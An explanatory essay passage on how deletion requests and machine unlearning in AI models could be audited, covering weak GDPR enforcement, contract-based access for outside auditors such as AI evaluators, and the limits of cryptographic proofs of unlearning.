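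The experiments don't fill this gap. Lin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,000 handwritten digits to estimate how unlearning affects its performance, and then simulated the audits. They also describe the European Union as having milder fines and more audits, and China as having steeper fines and less frequent mandatory audits of personal data handling. This difference could have many other explanations. Their account of Europe is also hard to follow, because they say deletion requests have fallen to a low level since 2022 but attribute extra audits in the Netherlands and Sweden to rising requests.

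According to the privacy group noyb, only 1.3% of cases before European data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. A company that expects neither an inspection nor a fine has little reason to pay for thorough unlearning, whatever powers Article 58 of the GDPR gives the regulator.

### Access by contract

Some AI companies already let outsiders test their models by agreement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo Research, another evaluator, has tested OpenAI's.

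These arrangements cover the safety of AI systems, not deletion requests, so a person can't ask METR to check whether Anthropic or OpenAI has removed their data. But a company could sign a similar contract with an auditor of deletions. If the contract granted enough access, the auditor could compare the original and unlearned models, read the deletion records and check which model the company serves to customers.

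A company might agree to this only if it could keep confidential information out of the auditor's report. That could cause difficulties in a dispute about deletion, because the evidence might be training records that the company considers confidential. The auditor would need at least the right to tell the data owner whether the check passed, which model it covered and what the auditor could not examine.

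A company that refuses such access could instead offer a cryptographic proof of unlearning, but the systems Eisenhofer and colleagues tested were practical only for tiny models. For larger models, an auditor still needs the company's consent or a regulator willing to use its powers.
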